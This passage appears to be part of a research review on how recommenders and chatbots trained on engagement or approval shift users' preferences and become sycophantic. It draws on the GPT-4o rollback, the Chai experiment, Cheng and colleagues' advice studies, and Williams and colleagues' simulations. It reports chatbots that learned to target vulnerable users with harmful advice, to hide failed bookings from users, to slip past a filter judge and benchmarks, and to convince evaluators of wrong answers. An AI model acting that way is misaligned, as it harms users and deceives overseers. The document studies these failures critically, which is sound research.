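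Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a crude alternative that showed random posts for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy even though a milder one did about as well. The similar reward also suggests that the advantage of tampering may be small, in which case a company could give it up without losing much. The comparison is slightly flawed, because about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side and would have polarised some users too.

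In his thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) extended the idea to recommenders that an operator deliberately rewards for shifting political beliefs. He presents this as a possible future use and does not claim that it is happening now.

### Penalising the shifts a recommender causes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that designers estimate a recommender's effects on preferences before releasing it. A neural network trained on records of what people saw and chose infers how their preferences changed. Designers can then simulate how the same people would change under a new recommender.

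A designer must still decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues did not try to define a good change. They chose some reference preferences that they considered fairly safe, which they call "safe shifts", and penalised recommenders for moving people far from them. One reference was the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other was the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, $u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$, as a stand-in for having no recommender. If $u\cdot x$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with preferences $u$, the new objective is

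$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\left(u_t\cdot x_t+\nu_1\,u_0\cdot x_t+\nu_2\,u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}\cdot x_t\right)\right],$$

where $u_t$ is what the user now prefers, $x_t$ is the item they chose, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. Imagine a recommender that turns a fan of cookery videos into a fan of gambling videos. The gambling videos score well on the first term, because the user now enjoys them. They score badly on the other two, because neither the original user nor the one with the random feed would have wanted them.

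Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The scores below are totals over a sequence of recommendations, and the penalised version weights all three terms equally.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
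| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by shifting users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The myopic system also shifted preferences this way, but to a lesser degree. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

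These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model instead, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised system's estimated combined score was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A designer relying on the model would have chosen the right system but badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

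The method depends heavily on the reference preferences. If these are people's initial tastes, coming to love jazz would count as a loss. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a similar case, in which a user becomes interested in politics for their own reasons but the recommender keeps serving their old interests. A random feed also influences people, since it shows more of whatever is most common in the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the penalty will sometimes block harmless ones. They also had to assume a rule for how preferences produce choices, and nobody knows exactly what that rule is for real people.

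Real users may also resist being steered. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. In its simulations, users who kept clicking at a fixed rate drifted furthest, those who steadily clicked less returned to their original opinion, and those who adjusted their clicking as they went kept the drift below a limit they had chosen. The model assumes that people can tell how far their opinions have moved, which may be the hardest part of resisting.

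### Do real recommenders change what people want?

All of these recommenders tampered with simulated users, whom the researchers had programmed so that they could be changed and so that changing them increased the recommender's reward. Dezfouli and colleagues used real people, but steered their choices in a game. Evidence about deployed recommenders has to come from other sources.

Companies use reinforcement learning to recommend content. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a live video recommender in which one change to the learning method raised watch time by 0.85%. The developers chose reinforcement learning on the grounds that recommendations change users over time. According to the survey, they never isolated this effect, so the gain may have come simply from showing a different range of videos.

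In laboratory settings, a recommendation can change how much people say they like something. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants received a prediction that they would like or dislike a piece of music, then heard and rated it. The predictions shifted their ratings, particularly when they trusted the system. Because participants rated the music moments later, the results provide little evidence about lasting taste.

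Audits of YouTube, in which researchers record what the site recommends, have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) covers one audit that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another of 800 political channels that found the site favoured mainstream and neutral content. Even an accurate audit of what the site showed would not establish whether it changed anyone's mind.

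Field experiments address that question directly. The best-known result is that switching off Facebook's ranking algorithm during the 2020 American election had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes, as Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* recounts.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found an effect by also testing the opposite change, from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X (4,965 people, according to Nature Asia, 2026) to one of the two feeds for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The shifts were modest. According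 to a blog post about the study, the share of people who prioritised issues that Republicans consider important rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who thought the Trump investigations unacceptable rose by 5.5 points. The experiment detected no change in party identification, and hostility between the camps did not change either, according to published reading notes on the paper.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which matches the Facebook result. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed. If so, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss changes the algorithm has already caused, because the accounts people followed under its influence still fill their feeds. Facebook's null result is therefore weaker evidence that its algorithm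 is harmless than it first appears. This doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had such an effect, since the two platforms differ in their users and content.

The X experiment is strong evidence that recommenders can affect political opinions, but much weaker evidence of user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it. The algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and their opinions may have changed simply because they read those posts. To establish tampering, researchers would need to show that the system recommends such posts because the resulting changes in users increase later engagement. They would have to compare it with a version that was not rewarded in training for engagement gained this way, which only the platform could easily build.

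## Chatbots trained on approval and return visits

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a feed selects from posts that people have written. The chatbot's developers can train it on how users react to its replies. Users may compare two replies, press a thumbs-up button, or keep talking and come back the next day.

### From comparisons to a reward model

To train a reward model, developers usually show a person two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each reply a score $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the reply. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer reply $y$ to reply $y'$:

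$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad\sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Suppose a user says something false, and the chatbot can either agree or correct them. If people prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, it gets a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which the probability of each reply is

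$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the chatbot before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation. In the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2\beta}$. A chatbot that agreed with the mistaken user 20% of the time at first would change as follows:

| Strength of optimisation, $\beta$ | Chance that the chatbot agrees |
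|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

A slight preference among the raters has become a strong tendency in the chatbot, because training pushes it towards whichever reply scores higher instead of reproducing the proportion of people who preferred that reply.

Best-of-n sampling can have the same effect. If every agreeing reply scored even slightly above every correction, the system would send an agreeing reply whenever its candidates included one. With the same 20% starting rate, that would happen 59% of the time with 4 candidates and 97% of the time with 16. Real replies also differ in clarity, length and other ways, so a small preference for agreement would usually have a weaker effect.

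Shapira and colleagues show that whether training makes a chatbot more or less sycophantic depends on which of its existing replies score well. Under weak optimisation, agreement with false claims increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few flattering replies with very high scores can increase agreement even if raters score corrections higher on average. Training has little to amplify if the chatbot almost never agrees with mistaken users. In their experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and corrective replies were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

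### How far human feedback favours agreement

Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants tended to praise an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

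To see whether human preferences could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a data set that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry formula in which a reply's score was a weighted sum of its features. The formula predicted 71% of the choices left out of the fitting, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

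No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped a reply to win, so the slight preference for agreement competed with a preference for accuracy.

Raters were less likely to favour accurate replies when they could not easily check them. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared a convincing reply that endorsed each one with a reply that explained the error. Crowd workers without internet access tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does may be a less reliable judge.

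Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. Selecting the best of up to 32 replies made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes and give biased feedback more often. Shapira and colleagues' analysis allows for such differences because the result depends on the replies a model starts with. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation being scored, the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies. This suggests that the reward model had learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

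Some sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so ratings could not be the only source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models at successive stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes imitating example replies as well as optimising for preferences, so the finding is stronger evidence of a link with assistant training in general than with ratings in particular.

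### The Chai experiment

Developers can train a chatbot on users' behaviour without asking them to rate anything. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took their labels directly from behaviour on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Chai's developers wanted to increase retention, which they measured as the share of new users still active a given number of days after their first conversation.

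The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, an open language model with six billion parameters, which the developers had trained further on novels and other literature. They collected 50 million partial conversations and labelled each reply automatically. Under one rule, a reply succeeded if the user sent a set number of further messages. Under another, it failed if the user pressed the button for a different reply. A third rule combined the two.

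A much smaller language model then learned to predict the labels and served as the reward model for best-of-n sampling, usually with four candidates for each message. The developers ran A/B tests of the chatbot with and without the reward model. They measured conversation length for at least twelve hours, then ran longer tests of retention on groups of at least 10,000 new users. Conversations were up to 70% longer according to the paper's summary, though the largest gain in its detailed results is 54%, part of which came from switching to a different version of the chatbot. Retention after 30 days rose by more than 30% in relative terms, so if 10% of users would otherwise have remained, about 13% did.

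One test compared the three labelling rules over the same 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that produced the longest conversations did the least for retention. Perhaps some replies kept people talking without satisfying them, while replies they didn't want to replace gave them more reason to come back. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

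Explicit ratings were less useful than users' behaviour. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Predicting whether a message would avoid the lowest ratings worked better, with gains of about 9% to 10%. The continuation labels were also free and available for every message, and each tenfold increase in this training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

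Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often. That assumption is reasonable for an entertainment app. Random assignment shows that selecting replies caused the extra use, but the experiment measured only use and satisfaction with individual messages, so it doesn't show whether the extra use did people any good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

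OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows how user approval can distort both a chatbot's training and the tests meant to check it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the system used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

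OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This could happen even if each signal still scored flattery the same way. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, flattery lowers the reply's total score by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises it by 0.2 points.

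OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the new model. Its scores on offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested a handful. Users preferred the replies from the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people.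 Employees started a discussion channel about the problem before the release.

OpenAI chose to trust its positive measurements over the doubts of a few testers, and released the new version over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

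The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If a chatbot learns to win approval through flattery, the flattery will tend to raise its score on a test that measures approval. It may also matter that people in such a test see only their own conversations. After the release they could compare examples online, and flattery that pleases someone can look ridiculous once they see that everyone receives it.

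The thumbs signal's contribution is less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its published account, OpenAI says more cautiously that the signal probably amplified the shift and that several changes may have contributed. Retraining the model with and without the signal would isolate its effect, but the account describes no such comparison. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the system learned to please customers immediately when it should have learned to help them. That is a fair criticism of the added signal, though OpenAI used other signals too.

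Some of the problem remained after OpenAI restored the earlier version, known as GG, which dated from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

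Flattery about a business idea may be merely annoying, but agreement can do more harm when someone asks for advice about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often chatbots endorse what users have done and how this affects people.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. For statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the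 user's actions 47% of the time, excluding replies that took no clear position.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the tests from March to August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper, which they posted that year under the same title. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the faulty update cannot account for that model's results. Newer models may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effects of the sycophantic replies, in points on seven-point scales:

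| Outcome | First imagined study | Second imagined study | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Perceived quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received sycophantic advice were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the advice more highly, trusted its source more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a warmer, more human style nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed the effect on their judgement, although they rated advice more highly when they believed a human had written it.

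Cheng and colleagues suggest that people preferred the sycophantic advice, even though it made them less willing to repair their relationships, because they enjoy having their views confirmed and like to see themselves as good. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as fair, honest or objective, and in the second study the effects were stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective. Someone who mistakes agreement for an independent opinion has a reason to value it beyond the pleasure of hearing it. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, so readers saw less that might challenge their own account.

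The live experiment's results are harder to interpret because it compared two opposed chatbots. According to the 2025 version, the researchers told one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. The imagined cases have a clearer standard, the Reddit community's verdict, though that reflects the views of a particular group.

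Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions, not whether people later apologised or used the chatbot again. Their closest measure of behaviour came from messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault in them, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

### Do return visits show that a chatbot is useful?

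OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

One good reason to prefer return visits to time spent is that people can judge the result before deciding whether to come back. A slow or confusing assistant can keep someone busy for an hour, but if its code did not run, they may go elsewhere next time. The Chai experiment gives some support for treating the two measures differently, since the reward model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention.

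The argument depends on users being able to tell when a chatbot has failed them. They can see when a program crashes, but they can't easily see that a friendship would have recovered with different advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to repair a relationship. Those were only stated intentions, but HH did better on actual daily returns in OpenAI's own A/B test, and the company still decided it was worse and withdrew it within days. The test covered only a short period, and a longer one might have had a different result if users had tired of the flattery.

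Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. An average across all users can also hide serious harm to a small minority. Return visits are therefore better evidence of value for tasks whose results users can check, such as coding, than for personal advice.

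### Feedback and retention after the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users try new models and comment on them before release. By August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness that did not depend only on whether people liked an answer at the time. It did not say how much weight it now gave ratings in training.

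That month OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Outside experts who compared it with GPT-4o found it safer, but some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and the company let customers choose among several personalities. This gives people more control over a chatbot's tone, but it doesn't ensure that those who choose a friendly one will get honest advice, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred sycophantic replies without recognising the sycophancy.

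OpenAI also continued to set targets for use. In early 2023, it had begun tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, and some employees questioned why this mattered. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff in October 2025 that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

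Such a target can affect a chatbot even if developers remove every approval signal from its training. A company can train several versions on other goals and then release the version that brings the most people back, even if it does so by flattering them. The outer loops that select among recommenders work in the same way.

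## When only a few users can be exploited

A chatbot trained on approval may treat users differently. Most people might give a poor rating to a reply that excuses a bad decision, while a few rate it highly. If something in the conversation distinguishes those few, the chatbot can get the most approval by being honest with most users and harmful to the few. Williams and colleagues call these few users *gameable*.

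### An invented example

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are gameable, and the two groups give these average scores:

| Reply | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Validating | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages $0.98\times0.8+0.02\times0.3=0.790$. One that validates everyone averages 0.214. One that validates the gameable users and is honest with the rest averages 0.802, the highest of the three.

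Targeting raises the overall average by 0.012, which could easily pass for noise in a product test. Among the gameable users it raises the score by 0.6. The optimiser can find this policy because the total score is a weighted sum over the two groups:

$$J(\pi)=0.98\,J_{\text{ordinary}}(\pi)+0.02\,J_{\text{gameable}}(\pi)$$

If the chatbot can respond differently to each group, it can raise the second term without lowering the first. The small weight weakens the pressure towards validation but doesn't reverse it. In a post about their work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A service with ten million rated conversations would have 200,000 from a minority of this size.

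The chatbot doesn't need to identify these users perfectly. With the scores above, validation has a higher expected score than honesty whenever a user is more likely than not to be gameable. Suppose 90% of gameable users use a certain phrase, but only 1% of ordinary users do. About 65% of the people who use the phrase are then gameable, so the highest-scoring policy validates all of them, including the third or so who would have preferred honesty. If nothing distinguished the groups, the highest-scoring policy would be honesty with everyone, because each user would have only a 2% chance of being gameable.

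### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues tested whether training would find such policies. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

The researchers trained the chatbot with an iterated form of *Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation* (KTO), which uses single replies labelled good or bad and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. KTO suits products with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because users normally rate one reply at a time. In each round, the chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth as good and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad, then retrained the chatbot on them. They stopped when the ratings levelled off.

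| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, theft or violence | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking-assistance | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, ask for more details or talk the user out of the booking |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
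| Political-questions | The user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations and never used one twice in the same run, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising them. In one published example from therapy-talk, a pharmacist considers selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot calls this borrowing and advises her to watch the stock levels so nobody notices.

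Harmful behaviour also rose significantly in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the training less carefully for these models and think more careful tuning could have produced more harm. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations, gave similar results on Llama but worked more slowly and less reliably. The problem doesn't depend on one model or on KTO.

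### Finding the gameable 2%

In those experiments, every simulated user was gameable. Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable and ordinary users in therapy-talk, the setting where they thought it least realistic that everyone would reward harmful advice. The chatbot received notes on each user, similar to those kept by the memory feature in commercial chatbots. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and ordinary users as able to make their own decisions.

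Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice. The gameable users received almost as much harmful advice as they did when they made up a larger share.

After training the chatbot with 10% gameable users, the researchers compared its replies to two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and feared losing his job because he was exhausted. Only the character traits in the notes differed. The chatbot urged the version described as dependent to take a small dose to get through the week, and suggested exercise or meditation to the other. When the researchers asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning, it usually presented harmful advice as good for the user, though this written reasoning may not reflect how the network chose its reply.

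The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, with half of the users gameable:

- They removed the notes and left only subtle differences in what users wrote. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- They gave both groups identical opening messages, so that only the later conversation could distinguish them. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users.
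- They made favourite colour the only difference, with red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people.

The optimiser could use a liking for red as a cue simply because it went with higher ratings for harmful replies, even though liking red doesn't make anyone easier to exploit. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing users as gullible may have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful with them. Because the cue in the second result was unreliable, a fifth of the conversations with ordinary users also went wrong.

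### Safety data and filters

One defence is to keep training the chatbot on safety examples while it learns from users. Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. Harm fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data. One likely reason is that the examples came from other kinds of conversation, so they can discourage harmful replies in general without outweighing the high ratings for harmful replies to the targeted users.

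The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried guiding it with a short instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In other versions, they used some of the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

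In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful. Some conversations that passed the filter included mild encouragement, and these received higher ratings than those with none. Training therefore favoured more encouragement, and the chatbot came to give much more of it than any conversation left in its training data. By the end, the judge was rejecting nearly all of the therapy-talk conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough if slightly worse replies consistently score higher among those that remain. It is hard to build a data set without this pattern, because each reply can be acceptable when judged alone.

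The filter failed differently in booking-assistance. The judge could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it began raising doubts about the trip instead of reporting the error. The judge often let these replies through. Travellers discover a false confirmation when they have no ticket, but if they are talked out of the trip, they may never learn that the tool failed.

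### Why standard benchmarks missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, the ones for wrong guesses and biased praise. They also used a public test of toxic language, in which a model completes unfinished sentences.

When every therapy-talk user was gameable, sycophancy and toxicity scores rose a little. When only 2% were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. The action-advice chatbot became less sycophantic on the tests while giving more harmful advice. Adding Anthropic's safety examples in therapy-talk lowered the sycophancy and toxicity scores considerably but did little to reduce the harm, so the chatbot looked safer on the tests than it was.

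The harmful behaviour carried over to new topics within each environment, and sometimes to other environments. For example, the chatbot trained on action-advice also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The benchmarks missed the targeted behaviour because their questions contained nothing to identify a user as gameable. When a reader of the post suggested adding such cues to the tests, one of the researchers guessed that the scores would be much worse.

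Overall ratings would not help much either, because detecting such a small change takes a very large sample, and the change is in the direction the company wants.

### Were the simulated users too easy to exploit?

The strength of these results depends partly on how the researchers wrote the simulation. They told the model playing a gameable overspender that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. In action-advice, users who took the risk had a good experience and then tended to rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. They also told the booking chatbot in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The experiments therefore can't show how often real users would reward such replies, or how quickly a commercial chatbot would learn to produce them.

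Williams and colleagues reply that a few such users are enough. Some people want validation, and some rate a reply before its bad effects appear. Others can't see what the chatbot did, or deliberately reward harmful behaviour. The researchers also argue that repeatedly deploying the chatbot on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

Their reply deals well with the objection that most people are not so gullible, but a model can target the gullible minority only if it has a usable cue to who they are and gets enough feedback from them. The simulation supplied a rating for every reply, whereas real users rate few replies and may rate them inconsistently. A large service could make up for this with the volume of its ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on people's "love" reactions to the Meta AI chatbot. Its input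 includes up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, which may contain such cues. The developers combine its score with scores from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A safety score can outweigh users' approval, but only if the safety model detects the harm, and the judge in booking-assistance often failed to detect it.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on platforms, including Chai, that are among the few publicly known to train on user feedback. This is some evidence that such training contributed to the replies, but they could have had other causes.

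### What happened with human evaluators

For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The study tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing.

In one task, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built from human judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. In the other, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward when a program passed its two easiest tests, a rough imitation of how people checked the code. The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per question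 and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

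Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they had not become careless. After training, the reading model's answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer self-contradictions. The programming model's code was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

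Williams and colleagues regard this as a conservative test, because the models had no information about the people who would judge them and could only learn tricks that worked on evaluators in general. A chatbot rated by its own users can adapt to each person. But for the same reason, the study provides no direct evidence that training on real people's feedback leads a model to single out a minority.

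### A failed replication

The study's training set-up has also been criticised in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and repeated part of the work. Carroll had co-led the study of simulated users, whose paper had cited these results in its support.

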